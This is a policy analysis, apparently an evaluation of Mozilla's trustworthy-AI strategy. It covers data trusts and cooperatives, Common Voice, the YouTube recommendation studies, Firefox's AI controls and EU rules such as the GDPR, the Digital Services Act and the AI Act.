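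Mozilla's other outcomes for products began with transparency (2.2), for which it suggested simple features, such as Netflix's labels explaining why it recommends a film, as well as data archives for researchers. Where useful transparency was impossible, it wrote, companies might need to reconsider using AI in areas such as health or credit. Mozilla hoped that investors would support businesses that did not depend on exploiting data (2.3), and gave the example of WhatsApp, which had charged users $1 a year before Facebook bought it. But it warned that even a company with paying customers might collect their data to train its models. Journalists and artists would help the public understand such problems and imagine alternatives (2.4), as ProPublica had done with its investigation of bias in software that predicts crime.

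### Who should hold the data

Mozilla put more hope in changing who controls data. The paper's chapter on products describes four models, which differ in who holds the data and whose interests the holder must serve. The table applies them to recordings of people's voices.

| Model | Who holds the recordings | Who is owed loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Information fiduciary | The company that provides the voice assistant | Its users, although it also answers to shareholders |
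| Data trust | An independent body that negotiates with companies | The people who made the recordings |
| Data cooperative | A body that the speakers own and control together | Its members |
| Data commons | A shared collection that anyone can use | No particular group, although a community may run it |

Suppose a company wants to train a speech model on the recordings. An information fiduciary would already have them, and its duty of care would only restrict how it uses them. Mozilla noted doubts in its research that this would lead to structural change. A data trust could refuse the request, or agree on the condition that the company not imitate anyone's voice. A cooperative could charge a fee and share it among its members. If the recordings were in a commons, the company could simply download them.

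Control over data conflicts with access to it here. Trusts and cooperatives give speakers more control, but small developers may find their terms as hard to meet as large ones do. A commons helps small developers most, since they have the least data of their own, but it is also open to the companies whose power Mozilla wanted to reduce.

Pure examples of models such as the data trust were hard to find. Mozilla's example of an existing data trust was UK Biobank, which holds genetic data from half a million people. Its trustees run a medical research charity, which is not quite the same as negotiating for the people who supplied the data.

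### The Data Futures Lab

To test ideas like these, Mozilla launched the Data Futures Lab in 2020. The Lab provided grants, advice and introductions for people trying new ways of managing data. *Mozilla's Four Organizations Rethinking Our Data Economy* announced awards of up to $100,000 each for groups that would test new models with existing communities. When the Lab offered smaller grants of up to $50,000 for tools and methods, it received more than 250 applications from 54 countries, according to *Mozilla's The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees*.

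According to *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy* (2024), a case study by Siegel Family Endowment, one of the Lab's funders, the Lab made $1.5 million in grants between 2021 and 2024 and funded 20 of the 383 projects submitted. Mozilla had raised about $6 million for data stewardship in 2020 alone, four times as much as the Lab gave out. Mentoring and events may account for some of the difference. By November 2024 the Lab was no longer a separate initiative, although Siegel Family Endowment reported that the rest of the Foundation was adopting the Lab's approach.

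The Drivers Cooperative, a driver-owned taxi service in New York, was a Lab grantee in 2022. *Mozilla's Data Futures Lab* gives its size as over 5,000 drivers, and Siegel Family Endowment later put it at over 9,000. Mozilla's support may have helped, but the cooperative already existed, so the grant cannot account for all of its growth. The drivers also cared less about owning their data than about a steady income. In response, the cooperative ran a pilot that guaranteed them at least $30 an hour before expenses. Its co-founder, Erik Forman, called the whole project a prototype and said it had nowhere near adequate resources.

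Another grant followed up on commenters' 2020 suggestion about Indigenous data governance. Te Hiku Media, a small Māori radio station in New Zealand, had used 300 hours of recorded speech to build language tools. It did not want to put its elders' stories on a site such as YouTube, where other companies might use them to train AI. In 2022 the Lab paid it to complete the documentation for a data licence under which anything made with the recordings must belong to and benefit the Māori people. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku said Mozilla's support had driven much of other communities' interest in the licence.

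These cases are promising, but a funder and its grantees are not neutral sources, and Siegel Family Endowment acknowledges that the Lab's effects were "hard to quantify". The Lab's former director, Champika Fernando, said the aim was to learn from each experiment even if the organisation behind it failed. By that standard the Lab did useful work, but it did not show that trusts or cooperatives could compete with the large platforms for users or data.

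### Common Voice and DeepSpeech

Common Voice, Mozilla's own data commons, grew much larger. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences aloud, and developers can use the recordings to build speech technology. "Creating Trustworthy AI" lists 4,200 hours of speech in 40 languages. On its later page about the Data Futures Lab, Mozilla gives more than 20,000 hours in over 90 languages, and by 2024 Surman and colleagues counted more than 100 language datasets, including many languages that large companies did not support. This is the clearest growth of any project the paper mentions, but the number of hours does not show how many useful products developers built with the recordings or how evenly the recordings are spread across languages.

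DeepSpeech, which was supposed to turn such data into working software, did not last. It was a speech-to-text engine, as *Mozilla's Project DeepSpeech* says, though Ricks and Surman mistakenly describe it as text-to-speech. It could run offline, even on a very cheap computer, so people did not have to send recordings of their voices to a company. Te Hiku used it for its Māori transcription tools. DeepSpeech's last stable release came in December 2020, the month Mozilla published the paper. Mozilla archived the code on 19 June 2025 with a notice that the project was discontinued. *Slashdot's Mozilla Formally Discontinues Its DeepSpeech Project* noted that this surprised few people, since there had been little activity for years.

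By then developers had other free options. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, more than thirty times Common Voice's 20,000. Whisper was the kind of building block sought under outcome 2.1, but it came from a company with far greater resources than Mozilla's volunteers and did not use any of the paper's models for governing data.

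### The turn to building and open source

From 2023 Mozilla put more of its money into companies and software. That March it invested $30 million to create Mozilla.ai, a startup meant to make open-source AI more trustworthy and easier to use. The investment was twenty times what the Data Futures Lab gave out in four years. In 2024, Surman and colleagues described the startup as still at an early stage, working on small, specialised language models that experts could adapt to their own fields. The investment showed that Mozilla was serious about building AI, but Mozilla.ai had few results to report by then.

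Mozilla Ventures, a fund for young companies, took up the investment outcomes (1.4 and 2.3) that the Foundation had left out of its plans for 2021. By the time of the review, it had invested $4 million in companies including Fiddler AI, which makes tools for monitoring and explaining models; Flower, which makes software for federated learning; and Lelapa AI, which works on African languages. These investments fit the plan well, but outcome 2.3 requires investors in general to support different business models, and $4 million from Mozilla's own fund does not show that they do.

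Surman and colleagues cited one finished Mozilla product, llamafile, which packs a language model into a single file that runs on a laptop. They also counted hundreds of open models from other developers, but concluded that open-source generative AI had not yet reached the mainstream because it was still too hard to use and to trust. The cost of computing was another obstacle, since a single advanced chip could cost $30,000 and training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of them. Open models have since become easier to use and much more common, mostly through the work of companies far larger than Mozilla.

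Developers also disagreed about what made a model open and what safeguards should come with it. Surman and colleagues cite Mistral 7B, a French model released in 2023 without filters to moderate its answers. Researchers found that it would give instructions for making bombs, and its open release had not made anyone responsible for fixing the problem. The company's founder replied that safety was the responsibility of those who built applications with the model. Mozilla organised workshops with Columbia University in 2024 to map the different meanings of openness, and published a framework for open-source AI in August 2026.

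In 2025 the Foundation returned to the question of who controls data by opening the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities and organisations can share datasets on their own terms. It moved Common Voice's downloads there. This arrangement is closer to what Te Hiku had wanted than a commons with no conditions is. That year the Foundation also began work on access to computing power, a gap in the 2020 plan. It joined the University of Cape Town in a three-year project to design and test shared computing facilities for African researchers, with money from Canadian and British public funders.

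## Consumer demand and regulation: the plan and the results

Mozilla hoped consumer demand would give companies a commercial reason to build more trustworthy AI, and that regulation would bind companies that did not respond to it. In the paper's summary, the Mozilla Foundation wrote that demand alone "will not shift market incentives significantly enough".

### How demand was supposed to work

The paper's chapter on consumers, *Generating Demand*, starts with people neglected by existing products (outcome 3.1). Some want more privacy, while others speak languages that companies ignore. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa supported 15 languages at the time, while Wikipedia was available in 299. Once better products exist, buyers must be able to recognise them (3.2). Ricks and Surman had hopes for Consumer Reports, an American testing organisation, which was developing a standard for judging products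 on encryption, data use and business model. They thought such schemes might be years away from reaching the public.

Information is of limited use to people who cannot leave a service. Someone whose relatives and clubs organise everything on Facebook may stay even if they distrust the company. Here the plan relies on pressure (3.3), modelled on the 1990s campaign against Nike's use of sweatshops. Campaigners knew that people would go on buying the shoes, so they asked for specific changes in the factories, and for monitoring to make sure the changes lasted. Consumer Reports put similar pressure on GoodRx, a drug discount company that was sending customers' data to 20 other companies. GoodRx stopped sending prescription data to companies such as Facebook. In 2023 it agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, $1.5 million for failing to tell customers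 about the earlier sharing.

Under outcome 3.4, more civil society groups would work on AI issues. Digital rights groups understood the technology but often had few ties to the communities it harmed most. Mozilla wanted them to form alliances with civil rights and refugee organisations, which had those ties but lacked the expertise.

### From concern to behaviour

Ricks and Surman were cautiously optimistic about demand because of a survey by Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment. In it, 84% of people said they cared about data privacy and wanted more control, and 32% said they had switched companies or providers over data policies. The second figure is more useful because it concerns what people did, but it is self-reported and does not show whether they moved to a more trustworthy service or what they gave up by switching. The survey also suggests why many people who cared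 had not acted. Of the 43% who felt unable to protect their data, 73% said it was too hard to work out what companies were doing with it, and 49% felt they had no choice.

Whether consumers act on their wish for privacy depends largely on how easy it is to do so. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most users refused, and Facebook's parent company expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022 as a result. Users only had to answer a question on the screen, without comparing privacy policies or giving up an app. The episode supports Mozilla's belief that people want privacy, but it took Apple's control of the iPhone to turn that wish into pressure on Facebook.

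The paper's main example of consumer protest is #DeleteFacebook, a campaign that began in March 2018, after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had secretly obtained the data of tens of millions of people on Facebook. Ricks and Surman write that up to 74% of American users adjusted their privacy settings, took a break or deactivated their accounts after the scandal, and that 24% deleted the app from their phones. They cite a Pew survey, but Pew Research Center's *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018) gives a somewhat different picture:

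| Action in the previous 12 months | Share of adult Facebook users in the US |
|---|---|
| Adjusted privacy settings | 54% |
| Took a break of several weeks or more | 42% |
| Deleted the app from their phone | 26% |
| At least one of these | 74% |

Pew's 74% does not include deactivated accounts, and a person who deletes the app can still use Facebook in a browser. The 24% should be 26%. The Next Web's *It turns out lots of people actually did #DeleteFacebook* (2018) printed the same wrong figure on the day Pew published. The timing matters more, because Pew surveyed people in late May and early June 2018 about the past year, and about nine of those twelve months came before the scandal. Some of these people were surely reacting to it, but the survey cannot show how many.

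Ricks and Surman acknowledge that the protest does not seem to have affected Facebook's profits or led to substantive changes in its privacy practices, and that direct consumer pressure in general "has only had limited impact". They suggest that a successful campaign in the United States would need to be linked to a complaint to a federal regulator. The third lever, consumer demand, therefore depended on the fourth, regulation, from the start.

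### The buyer's guide

Mozilla's main contribution to outcome 3.2 was *Privacy Not Included, a guide to connected devices that it launched in 2017. Reviewers checked each product against minimum security standards and explained in plain language what happened to its users' data. For example, they warned that Facebook could target ads at users of its Portal device based on how often they made video calls and which apps they opened.

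In 2023 the reviewers examined 25 car brands and gave every one a warning label. Buyers could learn a lot from the reviews, but they had no brand without a warning to switch to. The results were more useful to politicians. Later that year, Senator Edward Markey cited them in letters to 14 carmakers about their handling of drivers' data.

### Two studies of YouTube

Mozilla's longest pressure campaign concerned YouTube's recommendations. YouTube did not give researchers the data needed to study them, so in 2020 Mozilla released RegretsReporter, a browser add-on that let volunteers report videos they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. The add-on also counted the videos each volunteer watched so that Mozilla could calculate the rate of reported regrets.

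The Mozilla Foundation's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) uses data from 37,380 volunteers, of whom only 1,662 reported any videos. They sent 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021, and 71% of these were about videos that YouTube had recommended. YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for at least 70% of viewing time, so the 71% is weaker evidence against them than it looks. The comparison with searches is better evidence. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. The rate for recommended videos was about 45% higher, slightly more than the 40% Mozilla claimed. Reports were also more common in countries where English is not the main language, at 17.5 per 10,000 compared with 11.0 where it is.

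Research assistants employed by the University of Exeter reviewed 1,141 of the reports. Mozilla used their judgements to estimate that, under YouTube's own guidelines, about 12% of the reported videos should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended. Most regrets were therefore about videos that the rules allowed. Mozilla acknowledged that its volunteers might not be typical, that they might report some kinds of video more readily than others, and that the study could not explain why YouTube had recommended the videos.

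YouTube told The Next Web (2021) that it had made over 30 changes in the previous year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, now made up "significantly below 1%" of what people watched through recommendations. Mozilla's results are consistent with this, since 13.9 in 10,000 is 0.14%. Even so, Mozilla estimated that people watched 700 million hours of recommended videos a day, and 0.14% of that is nearly a million hours, if the volunteers and the videos they reported were typical.

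The 2022 study was much stronger because it was a randomised experiment. A new version of the add-on put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video, and Mozilla randomly assigned what the button did for each volunteer. Depending on the group, it sent YouTube a "dislike", "not interested" or "don't recommend channel", removed the video from the volunteer's watch history, or, for the control group, did nothing. Mozilla then compared each rejected video with the videos YouTube later recommended, and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video.

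According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Quantitative study*, 22,722 people took part between December 2021 and June 2022, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. The study produced 163 million analysable pairs of videos. Assistants classified 44,434 pairs by hand, and a model trained on their answers estimated the rest. The table combines the rates for the hand-checked pairs from Tubefilter (2022) with the reductions from the Mozilla Foundation's *Does this button work?*

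| What the button did | Bad recommendations | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 39% | – |
| Sent "not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Sent "dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| Removed the video from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Sent "don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The rates in the middle column are far higher than an ordinary viewer's because Mozilla mostly gave the assistants pairs that an early version of the model had selected. Across all pairs, the Mozilla Foundation's *Meager and inadequate* puts the control group's rate at about 2.3%. This means that if someone rejects a video but YouTube receives no feedback, about 23 of the next 1,000 recommendations will resemble it. If the 43% reduction applies to all pairs, "don't recommend channel" would reduce that to about 13.

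According to the New York Times, as quoted by The Independent, YouTube replied that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. It also said that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work. This is a reasonable objection to Mozilla's measure. Someone who rejects one war video may still want news of the war, and Mozilla itself conceded that a single rejection might not justify suppressing a whole topic. Judged only on recommendations from the rejected channel, "don't recommend channel" did fairly well, reducing them from about 0.4% to 0.1%, although a viewer could reasonably expect none. YouTube's defence is weaker for "dislike" and "not interested", which hardly changed what people saw.

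Tubefilter, a news site about online video, also criticised the study because its volunteers had selected themselves and because Mozilla's browser competes with Google's. Self-selection makes it hard to apply the rates to all YouTube users, but it does not explain the differences between groups, since Mozilla assigned people to them at random. Mozilla also has a financial reason not to antagonise Google, which is Firefox's main source of income.

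Mozilla also tested whether people would use an easier control more. Volunteers who saw the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for a group who did not see it. Feedback rates varied so much between people that this difference was not statistically significant. It became significant only when Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, which lowered the rates to 50 and 23.

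The two studies gave the public evidence about YouTube that the company had not provided, but they did not show that the campaign changed YouTube. The company had begun to reduce recommendations of harmful videos in early 2019, before RegretsReporter existed, and journalists and other researchers were pressing it at the same time.

### Firefox's AI controls

Mozilla's own browser, Firefox, provided a test of demand in 2026. Many users had objected to the AI features Mozilla was adding, so it introduced a switch to block them. *AI controls are coming to Firefox* announced the switch for desktop from 24 February, with separate settings for each feature. The switch covers newer features such as translation, link previews and a chatbot in the sidebar. *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* distinguishes these from older machine learning that ranks or personalises content.

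Mozilla's chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, told the news site CNET that by June about 1% of users had turned AI off entirely and another 3% had turned off specific features. PiunikaWeb (2026) concluded that the people who wanted to disable AI were a vocal minority. The Next Web suggested that most of those who had asked for the switch either never used it or found some of the features worth keeping.

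Few Firefox users felt strongly enough to change the setting, but the other 96% did not necessarily want AI. Some will not have known about the switch, and others may have ignored the features without turning them off. The count also excludes anyone who disliked AI enough to leave Firefox. The figures are also weak evidence of demand for trustworthy AI, since a person who uses Firefox's translation tool may have chosen it for its privacy or may just have wanted to read a page. Enzor-DeMeo said that the choice mattered more than the percentage, which fits the paper's principle of agency but not its aim of changing the market through consumer demand.

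### How regulation was supposed to work

Under the paper's plan, governments would first build expertise (4.1), because officials who do not understand a system cannot write sensible rules for it. They would enforce existing laws (4.2), which would require data from the companies (4.3). Governments would also fund trustworthy AI and require it in the systems they buy (4.4). For example, a city could refuse to buy software from a company that would not let the city test it for bias. Mozilla had no regulation objective for 2020, but it made Europe and Africa its priority regions for this work.

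Most of the plan's examples came from Europe, as commenters had complained, and the GDPR was the main one. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the right appears to cover a woman in Germany who applies for a loan online and is refused by a model within seconds.

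However, the lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if another law allows it, or if she has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 the court added that applicants are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. These rulings strengthened the law in line with outcome 4.2, but they came from individual complaints, not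 from Mozilla.

Enforcement in general was less encouraging. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, credits the GDPR with changing business practices and raising awareness of data rights, but cites research that found the law was enforced unevenly. The think tank lists slow procedures, underfunded regulators and long court cases among common obstacles to enforcing such laws.

### Harm to groups

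Even if Article 22 were well enforced, the woman might learn that the model rejected her because she had changed jobs twice in a year, but not that it rejects women more often than men with similar finances. That pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Mozilla argued in a policy post on data governance that individual data rights can fail to account for collective harms and that new laws should deal with them.

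Ricks and Surman raised a related objection to the EU's plans for AI. In early 2020 the European Commission proposed to concentrate regulation on "high-risk" uses, which it would identify mainly by sector and by the danger to the people affected. This works for a medical device, but less well for a recommendation system that makes each of 100 million viewers slightly more likely to believe a false story about vaccines. The risk to any one viewer is small, but the combined effect could lower a country's vaccination rate.

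The EU later dealt with this problem mostly in a different law, the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including those to public health and elections. Regulators can demand data and explanations of how recommendation systems work. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also apply for non-public data if they need it to study such risks. This is very close to outcome 4.3.

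In December 2025, the Mozilla Foundation (2025) reported that it and AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, had asked platforms for their 1,000 most-viewed posts and that every platform had refused. The same month, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, kept the approach that Ricks and Surman had objected to. It bans a few practices outright and imposes duties on high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Ordinary recommendation systems are not on the high-risk list, although the European Parliament had tried to add those of the largest social media platforms. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission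 proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit. Most systems already in use when the duties begin are also exempt, unless their design changes significantly. In late 2026, a borrower who is refused credit on the basis of an older model therefore still depends mainly on the GDPR.

### What Mozilla asked for and what followed

The Digital Services Act contains much of what Mozilla wanted, but Mozilla's YouTube studies are unlikely to have caused this. The Commission proposed the law in December 2020, seven months before the first study, and the proposal already included access to data for researchers and an option to turn off personalised recommendations. The European Parliament approved the final text in July 2022, two months before the second study. The first study could have helped defend these provisions during the negotiations, and the second could help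 regulators enforce them.

The Mozilla Foundation agreed with the EU that the rules governing AI had to change. In 2022 it asked legislators working on the AI Act to assign duties to whichever company was best placed to reduce a risk, to extend the public register of high-risk systems to the organisations that use them, and to let people who suffered harm complain. The final Act partly matches these requests. Public authorities must register most of the high-risk systems they use, but private companies generally do not have to. Anyone can complain to a national authority. However, more than a hundred civil society groups had already called for similar changes in 2021, so the overlap does not show what Mozilla contributed.

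Mozilla also sent comments to NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's guidance on AI risk is voluntary, so it would not have bound any company even if the agency had accepted every suggestion. In March 2025, Mozilla asked the Trump administration for both regulation and public investment in open-source models, according to MLex's *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025). The administration's plan, published that July, encouraged open models, which Meta and other large companies also supported, but sought to remove regulation.

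Mozilla's later proposals reflect the GDPR's problems with enforcement. *Pathways to a Fairer Digital World* (2025), Mozilla's submission on a planned EU consumer law, calls for centralised enforcement. It also argues that the law should be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, rather than a directive, which each country has to write into its own law.

In their 2024 review, Surman and colleagues claimed modest progress on both consumer demand and regulation. They found that the public was paying more attention to AI and that workers, from delivery drivers to Hollywood writers, were resisting its effects on their jobs. But they had not seen a wave of mainstream products that gave people a real choice, and called this "a key gap in the market". Governments were making progress, they wrote, but industry was giving them conflicting advice, and the technology was moving faster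 than the rules. In January 2025, less than a year after the review, President Trump revoked one of their two main examples of progress, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

### Support for other groups and the cuts of 2024

Mozilla also funded other groups' advocacy on regulation. In 2020 it helped start the European AI Fund, in which several foundations pooled money for civil society groups working on AI policy. The fund served outcome 3.4 as well as the fourth lever, and continues as the European AI & Society Fund. It may have influenced European law more than Mozilla's own submissions did, because it supported organisations that could follow a bill for years. Since the foundations pooled their money, it is impossible to separate Mozilla's share of any success from that of the other funders.

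In November 2024 the Foundation cut about 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy and global programmes divisions. It said advocacy remained central to its work and would continue within other teams. The decision was still hard to reconcile with the theory of change, which treated campaigns as the Foundation's main way to influence companies it could neither fund nor regulate. Ricks and Surman had written that such campaigns could be "a marathon" requiring sustained effort.

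The Foundation has since put more emphasis on shared datasets and computing power, but it still campaigns. After the platforms refused to release their most-viewed posts, it started a petition to make YouTube, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X disclose them. Another of its petitions, *Sign the Petition*, calls for openness, fair markets and enforceable rules, and rejects industry self-regulation.
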